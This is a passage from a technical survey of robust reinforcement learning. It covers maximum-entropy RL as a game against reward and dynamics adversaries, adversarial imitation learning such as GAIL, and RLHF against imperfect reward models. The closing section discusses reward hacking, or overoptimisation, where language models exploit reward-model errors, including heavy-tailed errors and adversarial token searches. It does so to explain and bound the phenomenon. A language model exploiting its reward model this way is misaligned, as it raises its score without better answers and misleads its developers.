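Over an episode, the adversary can therefore lower the return by at most ε minus κ times the total entropy. It achieves this with Δr = κ log π + ε/T, so the worst-case return is J − ε, which equals J only when ε = 0. The proof drops the constant −ε when it replaces the constraint with a penalty. The constant is the same for every policy, so the best policy doesn't change, but its guaranteed return is ε lower. *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Ashlag, Koren and colleagues, 2025) gives a later version of the theorem that does subtract ε.

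At ε = 0, the set's dependence on the policy also makes no difference to the worst case, because a fixed set that imposes the condition in each state separately has the same one. The same is true of the KL penalty.

### The two-armed bandit

Both papers illustrate the result with one state and two actions, whose rewards are 2 and 1. At κ = 1, the best policy chooses them with probabilities 0.731 and 0.269. The adversary changes the rewards to 2 − log 0.731 = 2.313 and 1 − log 0.269 = 2.313, so the learner is indifferent between the actions, as in the KL game. But both new rewards are higher than either of the original ones.

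The main objection, which Brekelmans and colleagues raise, is that the adversary in the entropy game can only increase rewards. A probability is never above 1, so −κ log q is never negative. The set contains neither the original rewards nor any case in which the designer set a reward too high. The policy earns 1.731 when the original rewards are right, which is less than the 2.313 it earns in the worst case over the set.

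They also object that MaxEnt RL assigns this state a value of 2.313, which is more than the learner could get from the better arm, and that the set shrinks as κ grows. For example, to raise both rewards equally, the adversary must add at least κ log 2, which is 0.693 at κ = 1 and 1.386 at κ = 2. Eysenbach and Levine wrote in an appendix that a higher κ surprisingly makes the policy robust to fewer rewards. In their main text, they recommend a larger κ to make the policy more robust to changed dynamics.

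To fix this, Brekelmans and colleagues propose treating the entropy bonus as a KL penalty for departing from a uniform policy. This lowers the objective, and every reward in the set, by κ log|A|, or 0.693 here. The adversary now cuts the first reward by 0.380 and raises the second by 0.620, so the worst case is 1.620 for both arms. The set contains the original rewards and grows with κ, and the state's value lies between the average reward and the highest one.

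| Policy | Original rewards | Worst case, entropy set | Worst case, KL set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first arm | 2.000 | 2.000 | 1.307 |
| Best for κ = 1 | 1.731 | 2.313 | 1.620 |
| Uniform | 1.500 | 2.193 | 1.500 |

The last two columns differ by 0.693 in every row, so they rank the policies identically and training is the same under either description. Both equations are correct, and they differ because of the size of ε. Setting ε = 0 in the 2021 condition gives the entropy set. Setting it to a budget of κ log|A| per step gives a set that contains the original rewards and whose worst case is the KL objective. Designers can use only the KL version, because its guarantee applies to rewards near the ones they wrote down.

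A still larger budget covers errors that the KL set excludes, such as a designer overrating one action and underrating none. Ashlag and colleagues write the condition with a budget of κ log|A| + ε per step, which lowers the guarantee by a further ε. They work out the extreme cases for a related bonus, the entropy of the states a policy visits, and suggest that action entropy behaves similarly. A short calculation for actions shows that the adversary can cut the reward of every action by up to ε as κ approaches zero, while only the average cut has to stay below ε as κ grows without limit.

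For continuous actions, π is a probability density and can exceed 1. The adversary can then cut the rewards of actions on which the policy concentrates, so the claim about increases holds only for discrete actions. But the entropy of a density also depends on the units used to measure the actions, so the problem of choosing a baseline remains, in another form.

One can also choose a set of rewards first and then look for a MaxEnt problem that covers it. Eysenbach and Levine do this by searching for a single reward function r\* that satisfies Σₐ exp(r\*(s, a) − r′(s, a)) ≤ 1 for every r′ in the set. For any policy, the MaxEnt objective for r\*, with κ = 1, is then a lower bound on the policy's worst-case reward over the set. They alternate between improving r\* and improving the policy. On ten five-armed bandits, each with five random reward functions, this method reached 91% of the best possible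 worst-case reward, compared with 60% for a uniform policy and 56% for a policy that maximised the lowest reward of each action. For problems this small, the linear programme for a finite list of rewards gives the exact answer.

### Changed dynamics

The 2021 paper's more ambitious theorem covers an adversary who changes the transition probabilities from P to P′. It requires positive rewards and sets κ = 1. The proof turns the change in dynamics into a change in reward.

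Let R be the total reward in an episode. The first step is a change of measure, which expresses the return under P′ as an average over trajectories from P:

E_P′[R] = E_P[ R · Πₜ P′(sₜ₊₁|sₜ, aₜ)/P(sₜ₊₁|sₜ, aₜ) ]

The product makes a trajectory count for more if it is likelier under P′. (If P′ allows transitions that are impossible under P, the left side can only be larger, because rewards are positive.)

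The next step takes logarithms and uses Jensen's inequality, which implies that the log of an average is at least the average of the logs. The proof applies it to the average over trajectories and then to the average reward over the T steps. With Δ = log P − log P′, this gives

log E_P′[R] ≥ log T + E_P[ Σₜ (1/T) log r(sₜ, aₜ) − Σₜ Δ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ]

The change in dynamics now appears as an amount Δ subtracted from a reward of (1/T) log r. The adversary's limit is

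E_P[ Σₜ log Σₐ,ₛ′ P(s′|sₜ, a)/P′(s′|sₜ, a) ] ≤ ε

The conjugate inequality from the reward game applies again, this time to the action and next state together. Their joint entropy is the entropy of the policy plus that of the next state. The result is

E_P′[R] ≥ exp( J(π; P, r̄) + log T − ε ), where r̄(s, a) = (1/T) log r(s, a) + H(s′|s, a)

Eysenbach and Levine call r̄ the pessimistic reward. The logarithm makes low rewards count for more, and the entropy term makes the learner favor states where the outcome is already random, which should be harder for the adversary to exploit.

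Their version of the bound has no −ε, for the same reason as before, and here the omission makes the theorem false as stated. One counterexample has a single state, two actions that each earn 10, and an episode of one step. The dynamics can't change, and the learner always earns 10. The uniform policy has an entropy of log 2, so the published bound is exp(log 10 + log 2) = 20. Even with the entropy added to the return, as in the theorem, the left side is only 10.69. The smallest budget that allows any dynamics is ε = log 2, and subtracting it inside the exponential gives a bound of 10. Ashlag and colleagues include −ε in their corresponding bound for state entropy.

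With the correction, the advice to train on r̄ still holds for a fixed ε, but the guarantee can become very weak. If transitions are deterministic, the original dynamics use up log|A| of the budget per step, so ε must be at least T log|A|. If the policy's entropy is also 0.1 below a uniform policy's at each step, a smaller gap than useful policies usually have, the bound shrinks by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, over 100 steps.

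The paper also argues that ε is at least the policy's total entropy, and that raising κ therefore enlarges the set. But in a discrete problem every P′ scores at least log|A| per step, so if ε equals the policy's total entropy, the set is empty unless the policy is uniform.

The limit on the adversary sums the ratios P/P′ with equal weight for every action and next state, whereas a KL divergence would weight them by probability. This sum is averaged over the states the policy visits under the original dynamics, so the limit depends on the policy. In one example, the next state is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and the adversary raises this to √2 and shifts the mean by β. β²/2 plus a constant must then be at most the budget ε, so the largest allowed shift grows roughly as √ε. But if the state space is unbounded, shifting the mean without adding noise incurs an infinite penalty. A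 steady crosswind missing from a simulator would be such a shift. Eysenbach and Levine say they don't know how their set relates to the KL sets in other work, and that MaxEnt RL may not be robust to those.

To use the theorem, a designer also has to know the entropy of the next state, which requires a good model of the dynamics. If the noise is the same everywhere, this term is constant and can be ignored. But the logarithm remains, so training MaxEnt RL on a reward x guarantees robustness for the reward exp(Tx), not for x itself. When T = 100, a difference of 0.1 per step in x becomes a factor of about 22,000 in exp(Tx).

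No entropy bonus can turn this lower bound into an equality. Ashlag and colleagues prove that a non-zero penalty can't equal the loss from a worst-case change in dynamics for every reward function if it depends only on the policy and the original dynamics. When the reward is the same everywhere, changing the dynamics doesn't change the return, so a penalty that doesn't depend on the reward would have to be zero.

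### The 2021 experiments

Eysenbach and Levine also tested MaxEnt RL on simulated robots, using the tasks' ordinary rewards instead of the pessimistic ones. The experiments therefore show whether entropy helps in practice but don't test the theorem.

The main comparison tested SAC on three walking and running robots (HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Hopper) whose masses changed after training. The other methods were DDPG, a standard algorithm, and PR-MDP and NR-MDP, which build on DDPG and train against an explicit adversary. Each result averages 30 episodes for each of five random seeds. SAC with a large κ did about as well as PR-MDP and NR-MDP, or better. Because SAC is also newer than DDPG, its advantage might not come from entropy, so PR-MDP and NR-MDP were also tested with larger networks, a second value estimate or more exploration noise. These changes didn't help much, except that larger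 networks made PR-MDP the best method on Hopper at high masses.

In another task, a robot arm pushed a puck to a goal, with an obstacle made of three 3 cm blocks placed in the way only at test time. The researchers used the same code to train a MaxEnt RL policy with κ = 0.01 and a standard RL policy with κ = 0.00001. The standard policy always took the same route and almost always hit the obstacle, while the MaxEnt policy used many routes and often got past it. When the researchers instead displaced the puck after 20 steps of the episode, only the policy with the largest κ coped with large displacements.

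Adding noise to an ordinary policy doesn't have the same effect as MaxEnt training. In a two-dimensional navigation task, the MaxEnt policy acted almost deterministically near costly regions and more randomly once it had passed them. It often avoided a new L-shaped obstacle. The ordinary policy with added Gaussian noise could also get round the obstacle, but it strayed into the costly regions.

The closest test to a real worst case was a peg-insertion task in which an algorithm searched for the most damaging shift in the hole's position. Both methods succeeded nearly 100% of the time for small shifts. Only MaxEnt RL still solved the task at 1.5 cm and 2 cm, and neither method solved it at larger shifts.

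The last experiment changed the rewards on four standard control tasks. SAC, with κ = 0.2, did much better under the adversarial reward r − log π than either a standard algorithm or fictitious play. This is weak evidence, because the average of r − log π is the return plus the entropy, which SAC is trained to maximise (with a smaller weight on the entropy) and the standard algorithm isn't.

### Later tests and counterexamples

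More recently, Ashlag and colleagues argued that an action-entropy bonus mostly adds noise around a single route, so a large obstacle on that route still makes the policy fail. A bonus for the entropy of the states visited can spread the learner over several routes. They trained policies with no bonus, with action entropy, and with state entropy plus some action entropy. For each bonus they used the largest weight that reduced the ordinary return by less than 5%, and they tested on 25 random seeds.

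State entropy clearly beat both alternatives in a grid maze with a large wall added at test time. It also did substantially better on the puck-pushing task with a wall in front of the goal, which is close to the 2021 experiment. With small obstacles scattered over the grid, both bonuses helped, action entropy slightly more. Both also helped when the goal moved, but state entropy helped more.

So the 2021 result for obstacles depends on their size and on how much return the designer is willing to give up for entropy. State entropy also has the practical weakness that estimating it takes many trial runs. With only four runs per estimate, its advantage on the pushing task was no longer clear. With a single run, the learner can raise that estimate by deterministically taking the longest route to the goal.

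*Viability of Future Actions* (2025) trained policies at several values of κ on Pendulum and Hopper without noise, then tested them using only each policy's most likely action, with random noise added. A higher κ lowered the return but made the policy better at avoiding failure under noise. This suggests that training with entropy can steer a learner away from risky states, so some of the benefit remains even when the deployed policy is deterministic, a case neither 2021 theorem covers.

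*Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) added noise to the learner's observations in two chaotic systems. For the Lorenz system, more entropy kept improving robustness. For the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which describes turbulent waves, more entropy helped up to an intermediate κ, beyond which the policy became less robust. Raising κ therefore does not reliably improve robustness.

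Maximizing entropy can also ruin performance when the rewards and dynamics stay the same. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives an example in which actions are numbers from −1 to 1. At the start, a negative action leads to a good state and any other action leads to a bad one. In the good state, actions between −0.1 and 0.1 earn +1 and all others earn −20. In the bad state, every action earns −1. The best policy goes to the good state and then chooses actions between −0.1 and 0.1.

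With κ = 1, the bad state has the higher value under the MaxEnt objective. The learner can act completely at random there, which adds log 2 ≈ 0.69 to the −1 and gives a value of about −0.3. In the good state it has to stay within a tenth of the action range, where the entropy is log 0.2 ≈ −1.6, so the value is about −0.6. SAC converged to the wrong action, while PPO, the paper's example of a method without entropy maximisation, found the right one. More training wouldn't help SAC, because the wrong action is optimal for the MaxEnt objective.

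Zhang and colleagues prove that one can build this trap into any MDP with continuous actions. Adding states can make the MaxEnt policy as bad as the worst policy in the original problem without changing the true optimum. The robustness guarantee still holds in such a case, but it is very weak.

They then compared SAC and PPO over five seeds. SAC did worse at steering a fast vehicle along a path, flying a quadrotor and controlling a four-legged robot, all of which have moments when only a narrow range of actions avoids failure. It did better on Acrobot, Hopper and a task with a wall between the learner and its goal, where random behaviour helps the learner escape a poor strategy.

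SAC and PPO differ in many ways, so this comparison alone doesn't show that entropy caused the failures. A modified version of SAC gives better evidence, because it also learned action values without the entropy term and used them wherever they differed greatly from the usual ones. This mostly corrected SAC's behaviour on the vehicle and quadrotor tasks, although Zhang and colleagues don't expect the method to scale to large problems.

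Entropy regularisation can also lower returns in the worst episodes, even when the designer has modelled the environment correctly. Ashlag and colleagues measure this with conditional value at risk, the average return in the worst fraction of episodes. For any κ > 0, they can construct an MDP in which the entropy-regularised policy does worse on this measure than the ordinary optimal policy by an arbitrarily large margin. An entropy bonus favours varied behaviour even when repeating the same behaviour is the most reliable way to get a good return.

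## Imitation learning as a game over reward functions

In imitation learning there is no reward function for an adversary to corrupt, only recordings of an expert doing the task. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give driving as an example. A driver trades off speed, following distance, lane changes and much else. Abbeel and Ng doubted that they could write down the right weights themselves, although they could drive. The missing reward function can be treated as the adversary's choice. The adversary picks the reward under which the learner falls furthest short of the expert, and the learner solves

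min over μ in M of max over r in 𝓡 of ⟨μ_E − μ, r⟩

where μ_E is the expert's occupancy measure. Occupancy measures in this section are shares of time that sum to 1, so the shortfall is an average per step. If 𝓡 is convex and compact, the order of play makes no difference, for the same reason as with any fixed set of rewards. A learner that copies the expert exactly has a shortfall of zero under every reward. Whether it can do better than that depends on 𝓡.

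### Matching the expert's features

Abbeel and Ng assume that the reward is a weighted sum of k known features of the state, such as whether a car has just hit something. Each feature lies between 0 and 1, and the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1. The return of a policy π is then w · F(π), where w is the list of weights and F(π) lists the policy's expected discounted total for each feature. If the learner's totals are within a Euclidean distance ε of the expert's, its return is within ε of the expert's for every allowed w.

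Their algorithm keeps a list of policies, starting with an arbitrary one. In each round it finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy on the list by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and adds it to the list. It stops when the margin is at most ε. The learner then picks one policy from the list at random at the start of each episode, with probabilities that bring its average totals close to the expert's. For fixed ε and γ, the number of rounds grows no faster than k log k. The guarantee holds even if the algorithm never finds the expert's real weights.

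The learner has to estimate the expert's totals from demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng prove that 2k/(ε(1−γ))² · log(2k/δ) demonstrations are enough for the guarantee to hold with probability 1 − δ. With three features, a shortfall of 0.1 per step and 95% confidence, that is about 2,900 demonstrations. The bound is loose, but it doesn't grow with the number of states.

### Doing better than the expert

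A learner that matches a bad driver's features also drives badly. In 2007 Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, avoided this by changing the set of rewards. They require the weights to be non-negative and to sum to 1, so the designer has to know whether each feature is good or bad but not how much it matters. The learner maximises its guaranteed lead over the expert:

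v = max over π of min over w of w · (F(π) − F(π_E))

If some policy has a higher total than the expert on every feature, then v is positive, and the learner beats the expert whatever the true weights are. Their algorithm finds such a policy by repeatedly shifting weight towards the features where the learner does worst relative to the expert, then computing the best policy for the new weights. The number of rounds grows only with log k.

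Syed and Schapire tested their method in a simulator of a three-lane highway, with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One expert drove slowly and tried to hit other cars and leave the road. It had 2.23 collisions and 8 off-road events per second. Abbeel and Ng's method reproduced these figures exactly, while Syed and Schapire's drove at medium speed, had no collisions and never left the road. Their method did the same without an expert, so the demonstrations seem to have contributed nothing in this case.

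Another expert always drove at top speed and had 1.1 collisions per second. Syed and Schapire's learner drove at the same speed and had 0.5 collisions per second. Here v is zero, because the true reward might depend on speed alone and the learner cannot drive faster than the expert. Having fewer collisions does not lower the learner's reward in that worst case, and it raises the reward in all other cases.

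Syed and Schapire suggest including both a feature and its negation when the designer doesn't know whether the feature is good or bad. If the designer does this for every feature, v is always zero. Any departure from the expert's totals then loses return under some weights, so the learner's safest choice is to match those totals.

### The worst-case shortfall as a distance

The same thing happens for any symmetric class of rewards, meaning one that contains −r whenever it contains r. Write

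d(μ_E, μ) = max over r in 𝓡 of ⟨μ_E − μ, r⟩

The worst-case shortfall can't be negative, because at least one of r and −r gives a shortfall of zero or more. It is symmetric, because swapping the two measures has the same effect as changing the sign of r. It also satisfies the triangle inequality. For any third measure ν, the shortfall ⟨μ_E − μ, r⟩ is the sum of ⟨μ_E − ν, r⟩ and ⟨ν − μ, r⟩, and neither term can exceed its maximum over r. The worst-case shortfall is therefore a distance between occupancy measures, except that with a small reward class it may be zero for two different measures, as when two policies have the same feature totals.

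Suppose there are three state-action pairs, with expert occupancy (0.5, 0.5, 0) and learner occupancy (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). The expert's occupancy minus the learner's is (−0.2, 0.3, −0.1). If the adversary can choose any rewards in [−1, 1], it gives +1 to the pair that the learner visits too little and −1 to the other two. The expert then averages 0 and the learner −0.6. The shortfall of 0.6 is the sum of the absolute differences, which is the L1 distance between the two occupancies.

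Other reward classes give other distances. If the adversary's rewards must lie in a Euclidean ball of radius 1, the shortfall is the Euclidean distance, about 0.37. This is the norm ball from the first section with a nominal reward of zero, but here the learner is penalised for moving away from the expert instead of for concentrating its visits. Rewards in [0, 1] give the total variation distance, which is half the L1 distance, or 0.3. That class isn't symmetric, but adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the shortfall when both measures sum to 1.

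A larger class covers more of the rewards the expert might have had in mind but needs more demonstrations. *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) allows any reward in [0, 1]. The part of its bound due to having only N demonstrations grows with the square root of the number of state-action pairs divided by N. With features, the corresponding error depends on k, which may be far smaller, but the guarantee fails if the features leave out something that matters.

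### An adversary that is a classifier

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, replace the hard limit on rewards with a cost ψ(r) to the adversary. By the definition of the convex conjugate, the learner's problem becomes

min over π of ψ\*(μ_E − μ) − κH(π)

where H(π) is the policy's expected entropy. A cost of zero for every reward would let the adversary punish any mismatch without limit, so the learner would have to match the demonstrations exactly. In a large environment the recordings miss most state-action pairs, and the learner would have to avoid all of those. At the other extreme, a cost that is zero inside a small class and infinite outside it gives back the apprenticeship methods above.

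Their own cost allows only positive rewards and averages a function of the reward over the expert's behaviour:

ψ(r) = Σ μ_E [ r − log(1 − e^(−r)) ]

When this is subtracted from the shortfall, the terms μ_E r cancel, which leaves Σ [ μ_E log(1 − e^(−r)) − μ r ]. Now write D for e^(−r), a number between 0 and 1:

Σ [ μ log D + μ_E log(1 − D) ]

This is the log-likelihood of a classifier that sees a state-action pair and reports a probability D that it came from the learner. The adversary's best choice is therefore the best classifier, D = μ/(μ + μ_E). Substituting this gives, up to a constant,

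KL(μ‖m) + KL(μ_E‖m), where m = (μ + μ_E)/2

which is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. (Most definitions halve the sum, but Ho and Ermon's does not.) In the three-pair example it is 0.15, out of a possible 1.39, and the three rewards are 0.54, 1.25 and 0. If the learner matched the expert, the classifier could only guess, every reward would equal log 2, and the learner would be indifferent between its actions, as in the KL game.

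The resulting algorithm, GAIL, is named after the paper's title. It resembles a generative adversarial network, in which an image generator trains against a classifier that tries to tell its images from real ones. GAIL alternates between improving a neural-network classifier, D, and making a small update to the policy with −log D as the reward. The saddle-point theorem identifies the solution but doesn't guarantee that alternating these updates will reach it.

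### Other costs and other divergences

Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, give a cost for every f-divergence. It is simplest to write with c = −r:

ψ = Σ μ_E [ f\*(c) − c ]

The adversary's total is then Σ [ μ c − μ_E f\*(c) ]. Maximising this over c separately for each pair gives Σ μ_E f(μ/μ_E), the f-divergence of the learner from the expert. GAIL is the case f\*(c) = −log(1 − e^c).

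For the chi-squared divergence, f\*(c) is c + c²/4, so the penalty is a quarter of the squared reward, averaged over the expert's behaviour. IQ-Learn uses this kind of penalty. In the three-pair example the divergence is infinite, because the learner sometimes visits a pair that the expert never does, and the adversary can lower the reward there without penalty. A later method, LS-IQ, averages the squared reward over both the expert's and the learner's behaviour. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026), which applies similar ideas to language models, notes that this measures the expert's chi-squared divergence from a mixture of the two. With equal weights the worst reward is (μ_E − μ)/(μ_E + μ), which lies between −1 and 1. The penalty now depends on the policy, but the payoff is still linear in μ for any fixed reward, so the order of play still doesn't matter.

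| Limit or cost on the adversary | What the learner minimises | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards in [−1, 1] | L1 distance | 0.60 |
| Rewards in a Euclidean ball of radius 1 | Euclidean distance | 0.37 |
| GAIL's cost | Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.15 |
| Squared reward, averaged over expert and learner | Chi-squared divergence from the mixture | 0.13 |
| Squared reward, averaged over the expert only | Chi-squared divergence from the expert | infinite |

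The values can't be ranked against each other because their scales differ. The choice matters most when the learner can't match the expert at all. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) describes an expert who passes an obstacle half the time on the left and half on the right. A learner whose steering follows a single bell curve can't reproduce both routes and may drive into the obstacle.

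Suppose the three outcomes are left, middle and right, and the expert's occupancy is (0.5, 0, 0.5). One learner always goes left. A second has occupancy (0.25, 0.5, 0.25), so it crashes half the time. KL(μ_E‖μ) is infinite for the first learner and 0.69 for the second, and these values are reversed for KL(μ‖μ_E). The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.43 for both. Ke and colleagues therefore recommend KL(μ‖μ_E), and report that in their experiments minimising it led the learner to settle on one side more reliably than GAIL did. That is sensible for avoiding an obstacle, but it would be a poor choice if the goal were to copy the variety in the expert's behaviour.

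### Errors that compound

The simplest alternative to this game is behavioural cloning, which uses supervised learning to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. It needs no interaction with the environment, but its errors can compound. Suppose a cloned policy has a 1% chance at each step of leaving the expert's path, and never returns because it has no data from states off that path. Over 100 steps, it spends about 37 of them off the path on average. A small prediction error on the expert's states therefore leads to a large distance between the policy's occupancy measure and the expert's, which the game's objective penalises directly.

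Ho and Ermon's main experiment compared GAIL with cloning and two apprenticeship methods, based on the linear reward classes above, on nine simulated control tasks. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trained the expert policies on the true rewards, and each demonstration held about 50 state-action pairs. On the larger simulated robots, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, regardless of the number of demonstrations. On Humanoid, the hardest, GAIL matched the expert in every setting, while cloning never got above 60%. Both apprenticeship methods did worse than random actions on a four-legged robot called Ant. On Reacher, a simple arm, cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL.

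These scores are based on one reward function per task, so they show that GAIL imitates well but not how large its worst-case shortfall is. GAIL also needed about as much interaction with the environment as the experts had needed to learn the task from its reward. Ho and Ermon set the entropy weight κ to zero on every task except Reacher, although their theorem relies on entropy to ensure that each reward function has a single best policy.

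Unlike cloning, GAIL matches the states the expert visits. It also uses a different divergence, so its advantage could come from either difference. To separate these effects, Ghasemipour and colleagues built FAIRL, which uses the same direction of KL as cloning but applies it to states and actions together. They concluded that most of the benefit comes from matching the states.

### Unstable training

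The game assumes that the adversary finds the exact worst reward for each policy. In practice the adversary is a neural network whose reward is always somewhat wrong, and the policy trains on those errors. *Reparameterized Variational Divergence Minimization for Stable Imitation* (Arumugam, Dey and colleagues, 2020) found that minimising f-divergences in this way was prone to numerical instability when the demonstrations showed only the expert's observations.

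*On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) examines how each method turns the classifier's output into a reward. Let ℓ = log(μ_E/μ), which is positive for state-action pairs that the learner visits less often than the expert does. GAIL's reward is log(1 + e^ℓ). AIRL, which minimises KL(μ‖μ_E), uses ℓ itself. FAIRL uses −ℓe^ℓ, which falls to about −14 when the expert visits a pair seven times as often as the learner does. FAIRL performed badly on every group of tasks, probably because its reward has no lower bound.

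AIRL did slightly better than GAIL on simulated robots with fixed-length episodes but poorly on small arcade games, where the learner can end the episode early. This is probably because AIRL's rewards are mostly negative. The learner's average of ℓ is −KL(μ‖μ_E), which is never positive, so a learner that can't yet imitate well gains by losing the game quickly. GAIL's rewards are always positive and give the opposite incentive. Adding a constant to every reward is harmless in the theory only because the theory fixes how much time both policies spend in the environment.

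Chirra and colleagues then had a language model propose and recombine reward formulas. They tested 200 candidates on one arcade game and kept

½ · sigmoid(ℓ) · (tanh ℓ + 1)

which stays between 0 and 1. On that game it raised the return by 12.5% over GAIL, the best of the existing methods. It also beat all of them on the two other arcade games, and most of them by most measures on five simulated robots, over 16 random seeds. The main difference is in how it treats bad behaviour. At ℓ = −2, which is typical of a nearly random policy, GAIL still pays about 18% of what it pays for an exact match, while the new formula pays less than 1%. But the formula doesn't correspond to any f-divergence, so nobody knows which set of rewards the resulting policy is robust to.

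The adversary's regularisation matters at least as much. On the three arcade games, GAIL's average score (where 1 is the expert's score) was 0.85 with an unregularised classifier and 0.32 with one regularised with spectral normalisation. The new formula beat GAIL in three of the five settings tested.

### Demonstrations and interaction

An obvious way to save practice is to start from a cloned policy, as Ho and Ermon suggested. Later experiments found that this hardly helps, because the cloned policy gets worse early in adversarial training. Xu and colleagues explain why. The adversary's first reward function is random, so it immediately pulls a good policy in arbitrary directions. Their remedy is to start with a good reward as well, and the cloned policy already contains one. If the expert maximises its return plus entropy with κ = 1, then

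log π_E(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

This is the advantage, which equals the true reward after potential-based shaping. In the KL game, shaping could change a policy's worst-case return by shifting it. Imitation only compares two policies from the same start, so the shift cancels. The logarithm of the cloned policy is therefore as good a starting point as an estimate of the true reward would be. Xu and colleagues prove a better bound for this method than for adversarial training from scratch, under mild assumptions, and report that it outperformed existing methods in experiments.

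In *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025) study what the learner gains from interacting with the environment. In their analysis, the learner uses demonstrations to estimate the reward and interaction to learn the dynamics. The number of demonstrations then depends on the size of the reward class, whereas for cloning it depends on the size of the policy class. Adversarial imitation should therefore need fewer demonstrations than cloning when the task has a simple reward but requires complicated behaviour. Interaction isn't always necessary, though. Dylan Foster and colleagues showed in 2024 that cloning's error can fall as fast as 1/N when the expert is deterministic.

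More demonstrations don't help if they are bad. *Towards Generalisable Imitation Learning Through Conditioned Transition Estimation and Online Behaviour Alignment* (2026) argues that adversarial methods depend heavily on the coverage and quality of the expert's data, and can make the learner follow a recorded trajectory in a situation it doesn't suit. A symmetric reward class makes this hard to avoid because it treats every departure from the expert as a possible loss.

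For an expert that acts randomly, the error generally falls only as 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) obtains a faster rate by penalising both players. The learner's objective includes a KL penalty for leaving a reference policy, and the adversary's includes an LS-IQ-style squared penalty. With K episodes of practice, the error in solving this game falls as 1/K + 1/N. The squared penalty helps by making the adversary less sensitive to noise. Under a hard limit, a small error in the estimate of μ_E can flip a reward from −1 to +1, whereas under the squared penalty it moves the reward only slightly, and the resulting loss is proportional to the square of the error.

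Zhou and colleagues state that the fast rate applies to the penalised game, not to the plain shortfall from the expert. With fixed penalties, the learner converges quickly to a compromise between the expert and the reference policy. Getting within ε of the expert would generally require shrinking both penalties along with ε. The paper's bounds grow as the penalties shrink, so the data requirement returns to about 1/ε².

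## Language models trained against an uncertain reward model

Developers of language models usually train them on comparisons as well as demonstrations. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second network, the reward model, then learns a score r̂(x, y) for each answer y to a prompt x. Under the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer y to y′ is a logistic function of r̂(x, y) − r̂(x, y′). Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to maximise

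E_π[r̂] − κ KL(π‖π0)

where π0 is the model before this stage. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Each prompt is a state and a complete answer is a single action, so only the reward is uncertain.

The reward model is least reliable on answers unlike those people compared to train it, and training can push the language model towards such answers. In 2023 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton trained language models against one reward model and graded them with a larger "gold" reward model that stood in for human judgement. The training score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Researchers call this overoptimisation or reward hacking.

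### What the KL penalty guarantees

Let r\* be the true reward. The conjugate inequality behind the KL robust set, applied to r̂ − r\*, the amount by which the reward model overrates an answer, gives

E_π[r\*] ≥ E_π[r̂] − κ KL(π‖π0) − κ log E_π0[exp((r̂ − r\*)/κ)]

Training maximises the first two terms on the right. The last term doesn't depend on the policy, so RLHF maximises a lower bound on the true reward. If the last term is zero or less, r\* belongs to that set, and the penalised score is itself a lower bound on the true reward.

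The exponential makes this last term very sensitive to large overestimates. Suppose the reward model overrates one answer by 5 points and gets all the others right, and the starting model gives that answer once in a million tries. With κ = 0.5, the last term is about 0.01, but it rises to 3.1 if the overestimate is 10 points. Underestimates make the term smaller.

If the errors follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the term is σ²/(2κ). With the best choice of κ, a policy at KL divergence D from the starting model has an average overestimate of at most σ√(2D). This bound is about 4.5 points for σ = 1 and D = 10.

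### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study heavy-tailed errors, for which the last term is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee at any κ. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than e^(−at) for every a > 0. They also prove that, for such errors, some policies have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting model.

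For example, suppose the reward model overestimates an answer from the starting model by more than t with probability 1/t³, for t ≥ 1. Overestimates above 10,000 then have probability 10⁻¹². A new policy that produces them one time in a thousand, and otherwise behaves like the starting model, raises the average overestimate by 15 points with a KL divergence of only about 0.02. A policy that instead produces overestimates above a million once in 100,000 answers gains the same 15 points with a divergence of 0.0003. If the tail were exponential, with probability e^(−t), producing overestimates above 10,000 one time in a thousand would require a divergence of about 10.

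If the true quality of answers has a light tail, a policy this close to the starting model can't give much better answers than that model does. So the score can grow without limit while the quality stays the same.

Kwa and colleagues also show that if error and quality are independent and both have light tails, and quality has no upper limit, then the quality of the best penalised policy grows without limit as κ approaches zero. This can fail without independence. In one of their examples, quality is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and the score has an unbiased error, with standard deviation 2, only when quality lies between −1 and 1. Selecting for very high scores then mostly finds answers with large errors, whose quality is at most 1.

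Kwa and colleagues measured two open reward models to see whether their errors are heavy-tailed in practice. The scores of 16,000 answers from Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normal, and an adversarial search over token sequences didn't find scores high enough to cause the heavy-tailed failure. A model that gave the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 from the starting model, and its average score would rise by less than 0.03. They conclude that these reward models probably have light-tailed errors, and suspect that dependence between error and quality explains the overoptimisation that Gao and his co-authors found. Bounding the reward also rules out the heavy-tailed failure, but if true rewards are heavy-tailed, as with a trading program's profits, bounding them introduces a new error.

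### Limiting the squared error

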